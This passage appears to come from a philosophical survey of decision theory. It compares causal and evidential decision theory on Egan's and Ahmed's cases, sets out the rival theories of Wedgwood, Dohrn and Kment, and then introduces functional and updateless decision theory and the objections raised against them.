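Pluralism has more trouble with the book. If there is no fact about which theory is correct, no book could contain the answer, and an agent who understood this would have no reason to pay for one. The gum cases are also difficult for pluralism. A simple version of the view makes it equally indeterminate whether to take the gum and whether to take the second million doses, yet most people find the right choice clear in both cases. A pluralist could add that an agent should give more weight to the version of rationality on which more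 is at stake, but she would then need Nozick's weights or something like them.

Spencer (2020), in *Rational monism and rational pluralism*, defends a different kind of pluralism. On his view, acts are permissible because they maximise some quantity, but the quantity differs between occasions. He builds this into a systematic theory meant to give good advice both in Newcomb's problem and in decisions where CDT's recommendation changes as the agent becomes more confident of what she will do. Such a theory has to specify which quantity matters when, so it gives definite advice where Bales's leaves the matter open. Its defenders also have to show that its advice in those unstable cases is better than CDT's.

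## Which cases tell against both theories?

Spencer's pluralism is partly meant for decisions in which CDT seems to give bad advice. Such decisions provide the main philosophical argument for a rival theory. Newcomb's problem alone doesn't provide one, because someone who would take both boxes can keep CDT and someone who would take one can keep EDT. But a person who thinks EDT is wrong about the boxes or the smoking gene, and CDT is wrong about another case, can't keep either theory without accepting advice she considers irrational. Andy Egan published several such cases against CDT in 2007, and Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, calls the resulting problem Egan's dilemma.

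### The psychopath button

In Egan's best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose these are his utilities:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | +10 |
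| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Paul is 5% confident that he is a psychopath, but he would be 95% confident of it given that he presses. Pressing doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath, so CDT uses the first figure and EDT uses the second:

Pressing by CDT: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Pressing by EDT: 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5

Refraining is worth 0 on both theories, so CDT recommends pressing and EDT recommends refraining. Egan thought pressing was irrational, and Dohrn found strong support for this judgement when he informally polled philosophers with no training in decision theory.

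The smoking gene case doesn't provoke the same reaction. There too the act is evidence of a condition it doesn't cause, but smoking harms neither carriers nor non-carriers, whereas pressing is fatal to psychopaths. If Paul ignores the evidence that pressing would give him about whether he is a psychopath, he ignores evidence about what pressing would cause. Lewis compared evidential theorists to ostriches for trying to manage the news. Dohrn thinks Paul would be the ostrich if he followed CDT.

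An evidential theorist who defends smoking by appealing to self-knowledge may get Paul's case wrong. In Huw Price's version of the defence, someone who abstains only to avoid bad news can't tell what his abstaining indicates, so he should disregard the correlation. Dohrn points out that, by the same reasoning, Paul could disregard the correlation between pressing and psychopathy, and would then have no reason to refrain.

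### Deliberating to equilibrium

A causal theorist can reply that 4.5 is only Paul's first estimate. His two credences are consistent only if he thinks he is unlikely to press. For example, if he would be 1% confident of being a psychopath given that he refrains, he must start out about 4% confident that he will press. But once CDT recommends pressing, he should become more confident that he will press, and therefore more confident that he is a psychopath. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, building on Skyrms's model of deliberation, hold that an agent should apply CDT with the credences she has when this process stops changing them.

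If Paul's confidence that he will press is x, his confidence that he is a psychopath is 0.95x + 0.01(1 − x), and pressing is worth 10 minus 110 times the second figure. Pressing and refraining are both worth 0 when his confidence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which happens when x is about 8.6%. Refraining looks better when x is higher and pressing looks better when x is lower, so his confidence that he will press settles at about 8.6%.

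*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has an example with three boxes, of which the agent may take one. A very good predictor has filled them according to her prediction:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent begins by thinking the three predictions equally likely, CDT favours red, which has an expected value of about £103. As she leans towards red, she grows more confident that the predictor foresaw red, and green starts to look better. If she leans too far towards green, red looks better again. With a nearly perfect predictor, her confidence can settle at two-thirds for taking red and one-third for taking green. Both boxes are then worth £110 to her, so CDT no longer favours red and gives her no reason to choose one of the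 two over the other.

Paul's deliberation also ends in an equilibrium, where pressing and refraining are equally good. This won't satisfy anyone who shares Egan's judgement that refraining is better. The causal theorist can answer that Paul has by then used everything he knows about himself, and that the benefit of pressing exactly offsets a one-in-eleven risk of death. But Paul can foresee while he deliberates that if he presses, he will at once be 95% confident that he has killed himself.

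### Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, each city looks worse than the other once Tereza decides on it, so neither choice is ratifiable. Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable either, since pressing looks bad if he supposes he will press and good if he supposes he won't. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood takes Paul's case to show that a rational choice need not be ratifiable, because Paul can rationally refrain from pressing. He allows that Death in Damascus may be a genuine paradox in which no choice is rational.

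On its own, then, Death in Damascus is a weak objection to CDT. If the cities are equally pleasant and Death predicts either choice equally well, EDT doesn't favour one city over the other, and it is hard to say what better advice CDT could give. Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds an option that makes the case more damaging. Tereza can pay to have a coin toss decide her city, and Death can't predict the toss.

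Suppose survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, the coin costs 1, and Death is right 99% of the time about choices she makes herself. According to EDT, either city is worth 0.1 and the coin is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so she should pay. Now let p be her credence that Death is in Aleppo. According to CDT, staying in Damascus is worth 10p and fleeing is worth 10(1 − p). At least one of these is always 5 or more, and the coin is still worth 4, so CDT never recommends the coin. Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help, because at p = 0.5 both cities are worth 5. If she follows CDT, she refuses to pay even though she expects to die if she chooses for herself and has an even chance of surviving if she tosses the coin.

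### Comparing options within each state

Wedgwood keeps CDT's states of nature, which are beyond the agent's control, and EDT's conditional probabilities, but he changes the measure of value. He takes his title from Gandalf, who answers Frodo's wish to live in better times by saying that people can only decide what to do with the time they have. An agent can't choose whether her circumstances are good or bad, so Wedgwood thinks that only the differences between options within the same state matter, not comparisons across states.

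When there are two options, he sets a benchmark in each state halfway between their values:

Value of A = sum over states S of P(S | A) × (value of A in S − benchmark in S)

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $500 above the benchmark in either state and taking one is $500 below it, so the theory recommends both boxes however accurate the predictor is. Paul's benchmarks are −50 if he is a psychopath and 5 if he isn't:

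Pressing: 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × 5 = −47.25

Refraining: 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × (−5) = −4.45

So Paul should refrain. In Tereza's case, fleeing lowers her payoff by 1 and Death is 99% reliable. With the payoffs given earlier, staying scores −4.4 and fleeing scores −5.4, so she should stay.

This theory therefore agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem and with EDT about Paul. In another of Wedgwood's cases, an agent must take either a left box or a right box. If a very reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take the left box, she put $100 in the left and $120 in the right. If she predicted the right box, she put $1,000 in the left and $500 in the right. An agent can therefore expect $100 from taking the left box and $500 from taking the right. But Wedgwood's rule scores them at −10 and −250 and recommends the left. He finds this acceptable, though many of the philosophers he asked disagreed.

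The benchmark causes more trouble when there are more than two options. Suppose it is the average value of every available act, including absurd ones, such as the agent giving all her money to a politician she despises. If we add two dreadful acts that are equally bad in both states, the rule switches from recommending the left box to recommending the right. Wedgwood proposes to leave out any option that is dominated or that the agent is virtually certain she won't choose. That removes the absurd acts, but it could also remove a good option that she has stubbornly ruled out.

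Even sensible options can lead to a cycle. In one of Wedgwood's examples, when only two options are available, the agent should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Whatever the theory recommends when all three are available, adding the third option must reverse one of these rankings. Wedgwood accepts this because he thinks an option's merit depends on what else the agent could do.

Ray Briggs objected by comparing choice to voting. Each option "votes" for whichever option looks best supposing the agent chooses the voting option, so a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting applies. The theorem assumes that A should rank above B if every voter prefers A to B. Wedgwood rejects this assumption for options, because on his theory all that matters is how well each option does supposing the agent chooses it.

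### Equal credences for every act

Dohrn keeps EDT's formula but changes the credences that go into it. Suppose the agent cares about a feature of her situation that her act is evidence for but doesn't influence. She knows that the feature is either present whatever she does or absent whatever she does. But EDT treats it as more probable given one act than another, so she knows in advance that EDT's comparison of the acts will mislead her. For such decisions, Dohrn proposes "fictive" credences that are the same for every act. His default is the average of the original conditional credences.

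He applies this to Price's example of Coco, a chocolate lover. As in the smoking gene case, a single condition leads to migraine and makes people eat chocolate. Coco's credence that he has the condition is 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he doesn't. If migraine is worth −100 and chocolate +1, the EDT value of eating is −89 and that of abstaining is −20. Using the average credence, 0.55, for both options gives −54 for eating and −55 for abstaining, so Coco should eat. In Newcomb's problem, using the same credence for both options likewise makes taking both boxes better by $1,000.

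For Paul, the average of 0.95 and 0.01 is 0.48. Pressing is therefore worth 0.52 × 10 − 0.48 × 100 = −42.8, so he should refrain. Tereza's average credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.5, so staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, and she should stay.

Once the credences are the same for every act, though, the formula has the same form as Lewis's. The results differ only because Dohrn replaces Paul's actual credence of 5% with 48%. Paul would refrain at any credence above one-eleventh. Dohrn rejects the actual credence because it would lead Paul to press, and because conditional credences reflect the evidence an agent will have after acting. He allows a cautious agent to use 95%, and deliberately leaves open how to balance caution against evidence.

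His default average also depends on how finely one divides the options. If Paul distinguishes eleven ways of not pressing, and would be 1% confident of being a psychopath given each of them, the average over all twelve options is about 8.8%. Pressing is then worth about +0.3 and is the best option. Paul can avoid this result by choosing a higher figure to be safe, but then he is relying on his sense of the danger to settle what the rule was supposed to settle.

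### Betting on the past

Another case of Ahmed's, Betting on the Past, raises a different problem, because CDT's advice in it is stable. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a version in which an agent must either raise her arm or keep it down. Each act is a bet on the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together guarantee that she keeps her arm down.

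| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | +$1 | −$10 |

She is certain that determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. If she raises her arm, P is therefore false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends keeping it down. But she can't influence the past or the laws, so CDT evaluates both acts using q, her present credence in P. Raising her arm has an expected value of 11q − 1 dollars, and keeping it down has an expected value of 11q − 10 dollars. Raising it comes out $9 better whatever q is, so CDT recommends raising it, even though she knows she will lose the bet if she does.

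More deliberation only confirms the advice. Once she is sure she will raise her arm, q is zero, and she expects to lose $1. According to CDT, this is better than the $10 she would have lost by keeping her arm down.

Wedgwood's and Dohrn's rules seem to give the same advice. On Wedgwood's rule, if P and its negation count as states of nature, raising her arm is $4.50 above the benchmark in both. Dohrn's rule uses an average credence in P, which is 0.5 here, so raising her arm is worth $4.50 and keeping it down is worth −$4.50. Kment remarks in a footnote that Wedgwood's theory gets Ahmed's cases right, though he thinks other cases count against it. To get the present case right, Wedgwood would apparently have to deny that P is a state of nature or refuse to assign a value to an act in a state that rules it out.

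The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. One act is better in both columns, and the agent can't influence which column is actual, though it is perfectly correlated with her act. A causal theorist who thinks, as Sobel did, that perfect prediction changes nothing about Newcomb's problem could consistently raise her arm. Ahmed and Kment think the certain loss shows that she would be wrong to do so.

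### Determinism and counterfactuals

A defender of CDT might blame its account of what would have happened if she had acted otherwise. If determinism is true and she keeps her arm down, she could have raised it only if the past or the laws had been different. On Lewis's account, the past would have been the same until just before the act, when a small "miracle" would have violated the actual laws. P would still have been true, because it concerns yesterday and the actual laws. Cian Dorr and others hold that the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different all the way back. On their view, P would have been false, and CDT recommends keeping her arm down.

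But Kment shows that changing the bet brings the problem back. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, together with yesterday's actual state guarantee that she keeps her arm down. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, the truth of this proposition would have been the same too, and CDT again recommends the losing bet.

Lewis's account has trouble with another of Ahmed's cases. An agent is highly confident that L, a deterministic principle, is a law of nature. She must assert either L or its negation, and scores 1 for asserting a truth and 0 for asserting a falsehood. Suppose L is true and she asserts it. If she had denied it, a miracle would have made L false and her denial true, so both acts score 1. Now suppose L is true and she denies it. If she had asserted it, a miracle would have made L false and her assertion false too, so both acts score 0. If L is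 false, she does at least as well by denying it. CDT therefore never favours asserting L, however confident of L she is.

Joyce defended CDT's advice in a version of the arm bet where the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. He argued that if the past and the laws settle her act, she isn't really facing a choice, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that they don't. On that assumption, raising her arm is better. Kment replies that the past could settle her act by settling that she makes a genuine decision. He also describes an agent who is almost certain of determinism and can bet for or against it. Betting for it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against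 it to win $1.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson proposed instead that she should disregard any outcome of an act that she is certain would violate the laws. She then ignores the possibility of winning by raising her arm and the possibility of losing by keeping it down, and gets the right answer. Kment adds a coin, tossed yesterday, that had a 40% chance of landing heads. Raising her arm now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Given determinism, she has a 40% chance of winning if she raises her arm and a 60% chance if she keeps it down. But either act could win or lose without violating any law, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes no outcomes, and their theory, like CDT, recommends that she raise her arm.

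In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow denies that we have to say either that the past would have been different or that the laws would have been broken if the agent had chosen otherwise. He reads CDT's counterfactuals as holding fixed everything except the agent's choice and what it influences. Her choice influences neither the past nor the laws, so on this reading it is false that either would have been different. If someone persuaded him that one of them would have been, he would conclude that her choice influences it after all.

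This reply preserves the original motive for CDT, and it helps with the case about L. If L's truth value would be the same whichever assertion the agent made, she should assert whatever she thinks more probable. But the reply doesn't by itself let a causal theorist recommend the winning bet in the arm case, because if P's truth value would also be the same whatever the agent did, raising her arm is still better by $9. Kment makes the same criticism of a later proposal by Sandgren and Williamson that keeps both the past and the laws fixed.

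Kment doubts that causal decision theorists can find a satisfactory version of their theory (CDT) by dropping counterfactuals and speaking directly of causes. Suppose the world will improve tomorrow if either of two buttons is pressed today, and you are certain that Mary will press hers later. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but that gives you no reason to press, because the improvement will come anyway. Gallow agrees, but argues that CDT has always concerned what an agent's choice influences, rather than what it causes in this sense. Your choice doesn't influence whether the world improves.

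### Keeping the unaffected facts fixed

Kment thinks CDT goes wrong in the arm bet by considering situations that the agent knows are impossible given facts she can't affect. If the past and the laws guarantee that she keeps her arm down, there is no point in asking what she would win by raising it. On his account, she should evaluate each act on the supposition that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect, including the laws. Raising her arm is compatible with these facts only if P is false, so it is worth −$1. Keeping it down is compatible with them only if P is true, so it is worth $1.

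The resulting theory combines EDT and CDT. Let D be the proposition that the unaffected facts settle whether she performs A, and let "A is possible" mean that A is compatible with those facts:

Value of A = P(D | A is possible) × EDT's value given D + P(not D | A is possible) × CDT's value given not D

An agent who is certain that the past settles her choice should follow EDT, and one who is certain that it doesn't should follow CDT. In Newcomb's problem with a 99%-accurate predictor, the first agent should value taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. The second should value taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one.

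Teddy Seidenfeld and Ahmed have objected to the sudden jump between these verdicts. Suppose the agent believes that the past gives one of her options a 99.99% chance without guaranteeing it. She should take both boxes, but if she became certain that the past guaranteed her choice, she should take only one. Kment answers that her credence about the prediction, on the supposition that an act is possible, jumps in the same way, so we should expect the values to jump too. This explains where the jump comes from, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the difference between 99.99% and certainty shouldn't matter so much.

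The theory also recommends taking one box more often than a two-boxer would like. Suppose the prizes are the usual ones, the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not the past settles the agent's choice, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. By Kment's formula, she should take one box if her credence that the past settles her choice is above about 0.2%. Few people can be so sure that the past doesn't settle their choice, so on this theory nearly everyone should take one box.

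Another result is stranger. An agent learns that exactly one of three statements is true:

1. L is true, and the past guarantees that she will deny it (60% likely).
2. L is true, and the past guarantees that she will assert it (10% likely).
3. L is false, and nothing settles what she will say (30% likely).

She is 70% confident of L, and Kment chooses the remaining details so that what she asserts is no evidence about whether L is true. EDT therefore recommends asserting L. But she can assert L only if statement 2 or 3 is true, and on that supposition the probability that L is true is one quarter. She can deny L only if statement 1 or 3 is true, and on that supposition the probability that L is false is one third. So she should deny a principle that she thinks is probably true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection.

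### Refinements and rivals

The table shows what each proposal recommends, using the earlier description of Tereza's choice. Kment doesn't claim to have solved Egan's cases, so his theory's entries for Paul and Tereza follow from its agreement with EDT when the past settles the choice and with CDT when it doesn't.

| | Newcomb's problem | Paul | Tereza | Arm bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Refrain | Stay | Keep down |
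| CDT, first credences | Both boxes | Press | Depends on her credences | Raise |
| CDT at equilibrium | Both boxes | Neither act is better | Neither act is better | Raise |
| Benchmark theory | Both boxes | Refrain | Stay | Apparently raise |
| Equal credences | Both boxes | Refrain | Stay | Raise |
| Fixed facts, choice settled | One box | Refrain | Stay | Keep down |
| Fixed facts, choice not settled | Both boxes | Press | Depends on her credences | Does not arise |

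Deliberating to equilibrium refines CDT. It keeps Lewis's formula and adds a requirement about when to use it, much as Huttegger's model does for EDT. The replies to Ahmed by Joyce and by Sandgren and Williamson also keep CDT's advice in ordinary decisions, and they restrict which possibilities the agent considers.

Wedgwood's theory is a rival, since it doesn't maximise expected utility, and it can conflict with both EDT and CDT in the same decision. Suppose the agent choosing between the left and right boxes is 97% confident that the predictor foresaw left. CDT values the left box at $127 and the right at about $131, so it recommends the right, as does EDT. Wedgwood's theory recommends the left. Dohrn's rule also recommends the left, which it values at $550, against $310 for the right. Dohrn calls this rule a modified EDT, but it is a rival too. Kment's theory is a rival because what it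 recommends in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent thinks the past settles her choice, and that belief makes no difference to what EDT or CDT recommends.

A committed one-boxer doesn't need any of these theories. EDT already implies that Paul should refrain, that Tereza should pay for the coin, and that the agent in the arm bet should keep her arm down, so for the one-boxer Egan's and Ahmed's cases are further evidence for EDT. These cases support a new theory only for someone who is also convinced that EDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem or the smoking gene.

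If such a person accepts dominance whenever she can't influence the states, she will take both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, but also the losing bet on the past. Kment restricts dominance to cases where supposing that either act is possible leaves her credences about the states unchanged. This lets her take the winning bet, but if she thinks the past settles her choice, she can no longer use dominance to defend two-boxing.

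## Are functional and updateless decision theory new theories?

Gibbard and Harper argued that nobody can consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking gene case. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends both in the standard versions, but a family of theories from outside academic philosophy does. These theories developed on LessWrong, an internet forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Yudkowsky proposed a "timeless" decision theory there, and in August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai posted what became known as updateless decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) develops the family's ideas most fully. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the Journal of Philosophy in 2020, presents a version of functional decision theory (FDT).

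### Setting the output instead of the act

If two calculators on opposite sides of the world both add 6288 and 1048, both will display 7336, though neither affects the other. Imagining a different sum means imagining a different number on both displays. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on that function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match without any such dependence. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, since a clerk who copies the first calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

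An agent's decision procedure is also a function, one that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A predictor with an accurate model of her is like the second calculator. FDT therefore tells her to ask which output of this procedure would have the best results. Write x for what she has observed and V for utility:

CDT: choose the a with the highest expected V given do(act = a) and x

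FDT: choose the a with the highest expected V given do(output of my procedure on x = a)

In FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output to both the act and the prediction. Setting the output therefore changes both, so FDT gives the two options the same values as EDT and recommends taking one box. In the smoking case, no arrow runs from the output to the gene or to cancer, because neither models anyone's reasoning. Setting the output changes only whether the agent smokes, so FDT recommends smoking.

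The two rules also use x differently, and this matters as much as the first difference. CDT conditions on x, while FDT uses x only to pick out which output to set.

### Four cases

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin choose separately, knowing that they reason in the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, which is better by $1,000 whatever the twin does. FDT compares a world where their shared procedure returns "cooperate" with one where it returns "defect", and so recommends cooperating. EDT also recommends cooperating, because cooperating is excellent evidence that the twin cooperates.

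Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and she counts her death as a loss of $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce payment, but he judges correctly 99% of the time whether she will pay. Once she has arrived, paying gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. FDT recommends paying. Someone who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who would refuse has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, because the driver usually leaves her behind.

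The third case, XOR blackmail, comes from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). There is a rumour that the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter if exactly one of these holds: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. The case is named after XOR, the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

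Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house has no termites and refusing is conclusive evidence that it does, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't remove termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because the output of her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is 2%, someone who would refuse has an expected loss of $20,000. Someone who would pay also loses $1,000 in the 98% of cases where the house has no termites, which raises the expected loss to $20,980. Self-knowledge helped EDT in the smoking case, but it doesn't help here, because the letter links the agent's payment to the state of the house even if she knows exactly why she is inclined to pay. A committed evidential theorist can reply that nobody who pays after receiving the letter has termites.

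Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid had it landed heads. The coin has landed heads, and he asks for the money. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, since paying now brings her nothing. But with a perfect predictor, the expected value of being someone who pays was 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT would both have endorsed paying before the toss. FDT and updateless theory recommend paying even after the coin has landed.

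| | CDT | EDT | FDT and updateless theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

### Choosing before updating

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an artificial intelligence. The algorithm receives an input, which includes all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. It has a prior probability for each program that the world might be. For each possible output, it works out how these programs would run if it returned that output for that input, and it picks the output with the best overall result. Its observations never change these probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, heads and tails each keep a weight of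 one half, so the $10,000 still counts in the calculation after the coin lands heads.

This usually gives the same answer as updating, even though it sounds like ignoring evidence. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores points for accuracy. After one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent who updates, because its answer to "one red ball so far" affects the score only in runs where the first ball was red. The methods give different answers only if what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another.

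Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time, which can go wrong. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. Button C pays $3. Buttons A and B each pay $4 if she would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. If she thinks she would have been equally likely to press A or B, each is worth $2 to her, so she presses C. A policy of pressing A either way would have paid $4. Dai's later version therefore evaluates whole policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

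EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a way the world might turn out, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm follows f. The algorithm finds the best f before receiving any input, and afterwards just looks up what f prescribes. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to choose policies, but leave this out of their formula because, as far as they know, it makes a difference only in problems with several agents.

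FDT thus changes CDT in two ways. It sets the output instead of the act, and it keeps the agent's prior beliefs instead of updating them. A theory can make either change without the other.

| | Set the act, update first (CDT) | Set the output, update first | Set the act, keep prior beliefs | Set the output, keep prior beliefs (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
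| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The twin case needs only the new variable, but the hitchhiker needs both changes. If she updates first, she already knows she is in the city, so the driver's judgement no longer matters. If she keeps her prior beliefs but sets only her act, she holds the driver's judgement fixed, so paying costs her $1,000 whenever he rescues her and never makes a rescue more likely. Counterfactual mugging needs both changes for the same reasons, and XOR blackmail needs neither.

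An evidential theorist needs only one change to reach FDT's verdicts in all four cases without appealing to subjunctive dependence. She must evaluate policies by their conditional expected value, using her prior beliefs. She already cooperates with her twin. The expected losses given above for the hitchhiker and the termites are conditional on the agent's policy, so with this change she will pay the driver and ignore the letter. She will also pay in counterfactual mugging.

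To show that the new variable improves on this updateless EDT, a functional theorist needs cases like the smoking gene, where the output of someone's reasoning is evidence about something that doesn't depend on it. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking case is badly confused and unfair to EDT, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Like Sjölander, they note that the correlation would disappear if everyone followed EDT.

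One of their replacements is the cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she decided, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will decide on the $1, taking the $100 would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so EDT assigns that act a value of about −$900 and recommends taking the $1. This is a serious objection to conditioning on physical acts, but an evidential theorist can condition on her decision instead, as Jeffrey's work on ratifiability suggests. Deciding on the $100 is not evidence of a cosmic ray, so it is worth about $100.

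### Act, innards or algorithm

In *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon accepts that causal graphs give a clear meaning to "what would happen if", but observes that someone still has to decide which variable to set. She describes at least three options. An agent who sets her act is a causal decision theorist. An agent can instead set her "innards", the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions. In Newcomb's problem, this circuitry affects both what she does and what the predictor finds when he scans her, so she takes one box. A third option is to set the output of the abstract computation that her circuitry carries out, as in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

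The last two options, setting her circuitry and setting the output of her computation, differ only when a similar agent has never examined her. Suppose she plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger on another planet who independently arrived at the same decision procedure. Her circuitry doesn't influence the stranger, so she defects if that is what she sets. She cooperates if she sets the output of the computation, because the stranger's choice is an output of the same computation.

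The predictor in Newcomb's problem, the driver and the coin-tosser all form their opinions by examining the agent. In these cases, she could suppose that she had always had a different disposition, and ordinary causal reasoning would tell her that they would have detected it. Schwarz makes a similar suggestion in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks why the agent can't just suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in the present problem. That supposition could be true, whereas FDT has her suppose something that couldn't be, that a mathematical function has a different value from its actual one.

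Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision procedure. They reject it because the predictor has modelled the procedure she really uses, so she would also have to imagine his prediction changing to match. But if he built the model by examining her, she can imagine that change without contradicting any mathematics. FDT therefore needs its impossible suppositions only for agents like the stranger.

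### If a computation had a different output

Every theory of choice needs a way to construct hypothetical worlds in which the agent does something she won't actually do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the theories by how much these worlds differ from the real one. CDT's differ minimally, EDT's differ a lot, and FDT's are somewhere in between. The difficulty for FDT is that a function couldn't have had different values. If the agent's procedure returns "pay", then the claim that it returns "refuse" is necessarily false, like the claim that 6288 + 1048 = 3159.

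Schwarz thinks we have no good account of what would follow from such a supposition. Mathematicians who suppose a falsehood in order to refute it accept whatever they can derive from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be both empty and full. If the agent instead blocks some of the derivations, her hypothetical beliefs will violate the laws of probability, because she will still be certain of elementary arithmetic that rules out what she is supposing. Schwarz also asks how much else should change. If FDT recommends one act in this problem and another in a different problem, it isn't clear whether the agent may hold the recommendation in the other problem fixed when she supposes a different one here.

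Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs only the small part of the general theory that lets her judge how a predictor's model would change if her own procedure returned something else. People already seem to do this fairly well. In the meantime, FDT can take a graph of logical dependence as given, just as CDT takes a causal graph as given.

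The comparison with CDT's graphs is less reassuring than it sounds, because Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. In the example from number theory, someone who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true can assign conditional probabilities to what follows from either answer, and an agent who hasn't finished deliberating could treat her own output in the same way. But she would then be conditioning on the output instead of intervening on it, so her theory would be a version of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional theorists hope for such a version.

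They also argue that CDT is no better off, because if the world is deterministic, only one act is really possible, and a causal theorist has to imagine impossible things too. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, adds an example in which this leads to a losing bet. A causal agent in Death in Damascus who settles on going to either city with equal probability calculates as if she had an even chance of survival. She would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if she survives, though Death will find her wherever she goes. Schwarz rejects the comparison. He says that when a causal theorist imagines taking one box, she imagines her decision procedure recommending one box, which is not mathematically impossible. She holds the prediction fixed, which she can do consistently because a predictor can be wrong.

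MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, argues that FDT is also deeply indeterminate, partly because there is no sharp fact about which systems run the same algorithm. Suppose two calculators agree on every sum below a million but give different answers for larger ones. They compute the same function if we consider only small sums, and different functions otherwise. Two people's ways of reasoning will nearly always differ somewhere, so it is unclear whether a voter shares a procedure with a million others or with nobody. EDT avoids this problem because it requires only a degree of correlation. To apply FDT, we also have to know which correlations come from a shared computation, because only those count.

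### Doing without logical counterfactuals

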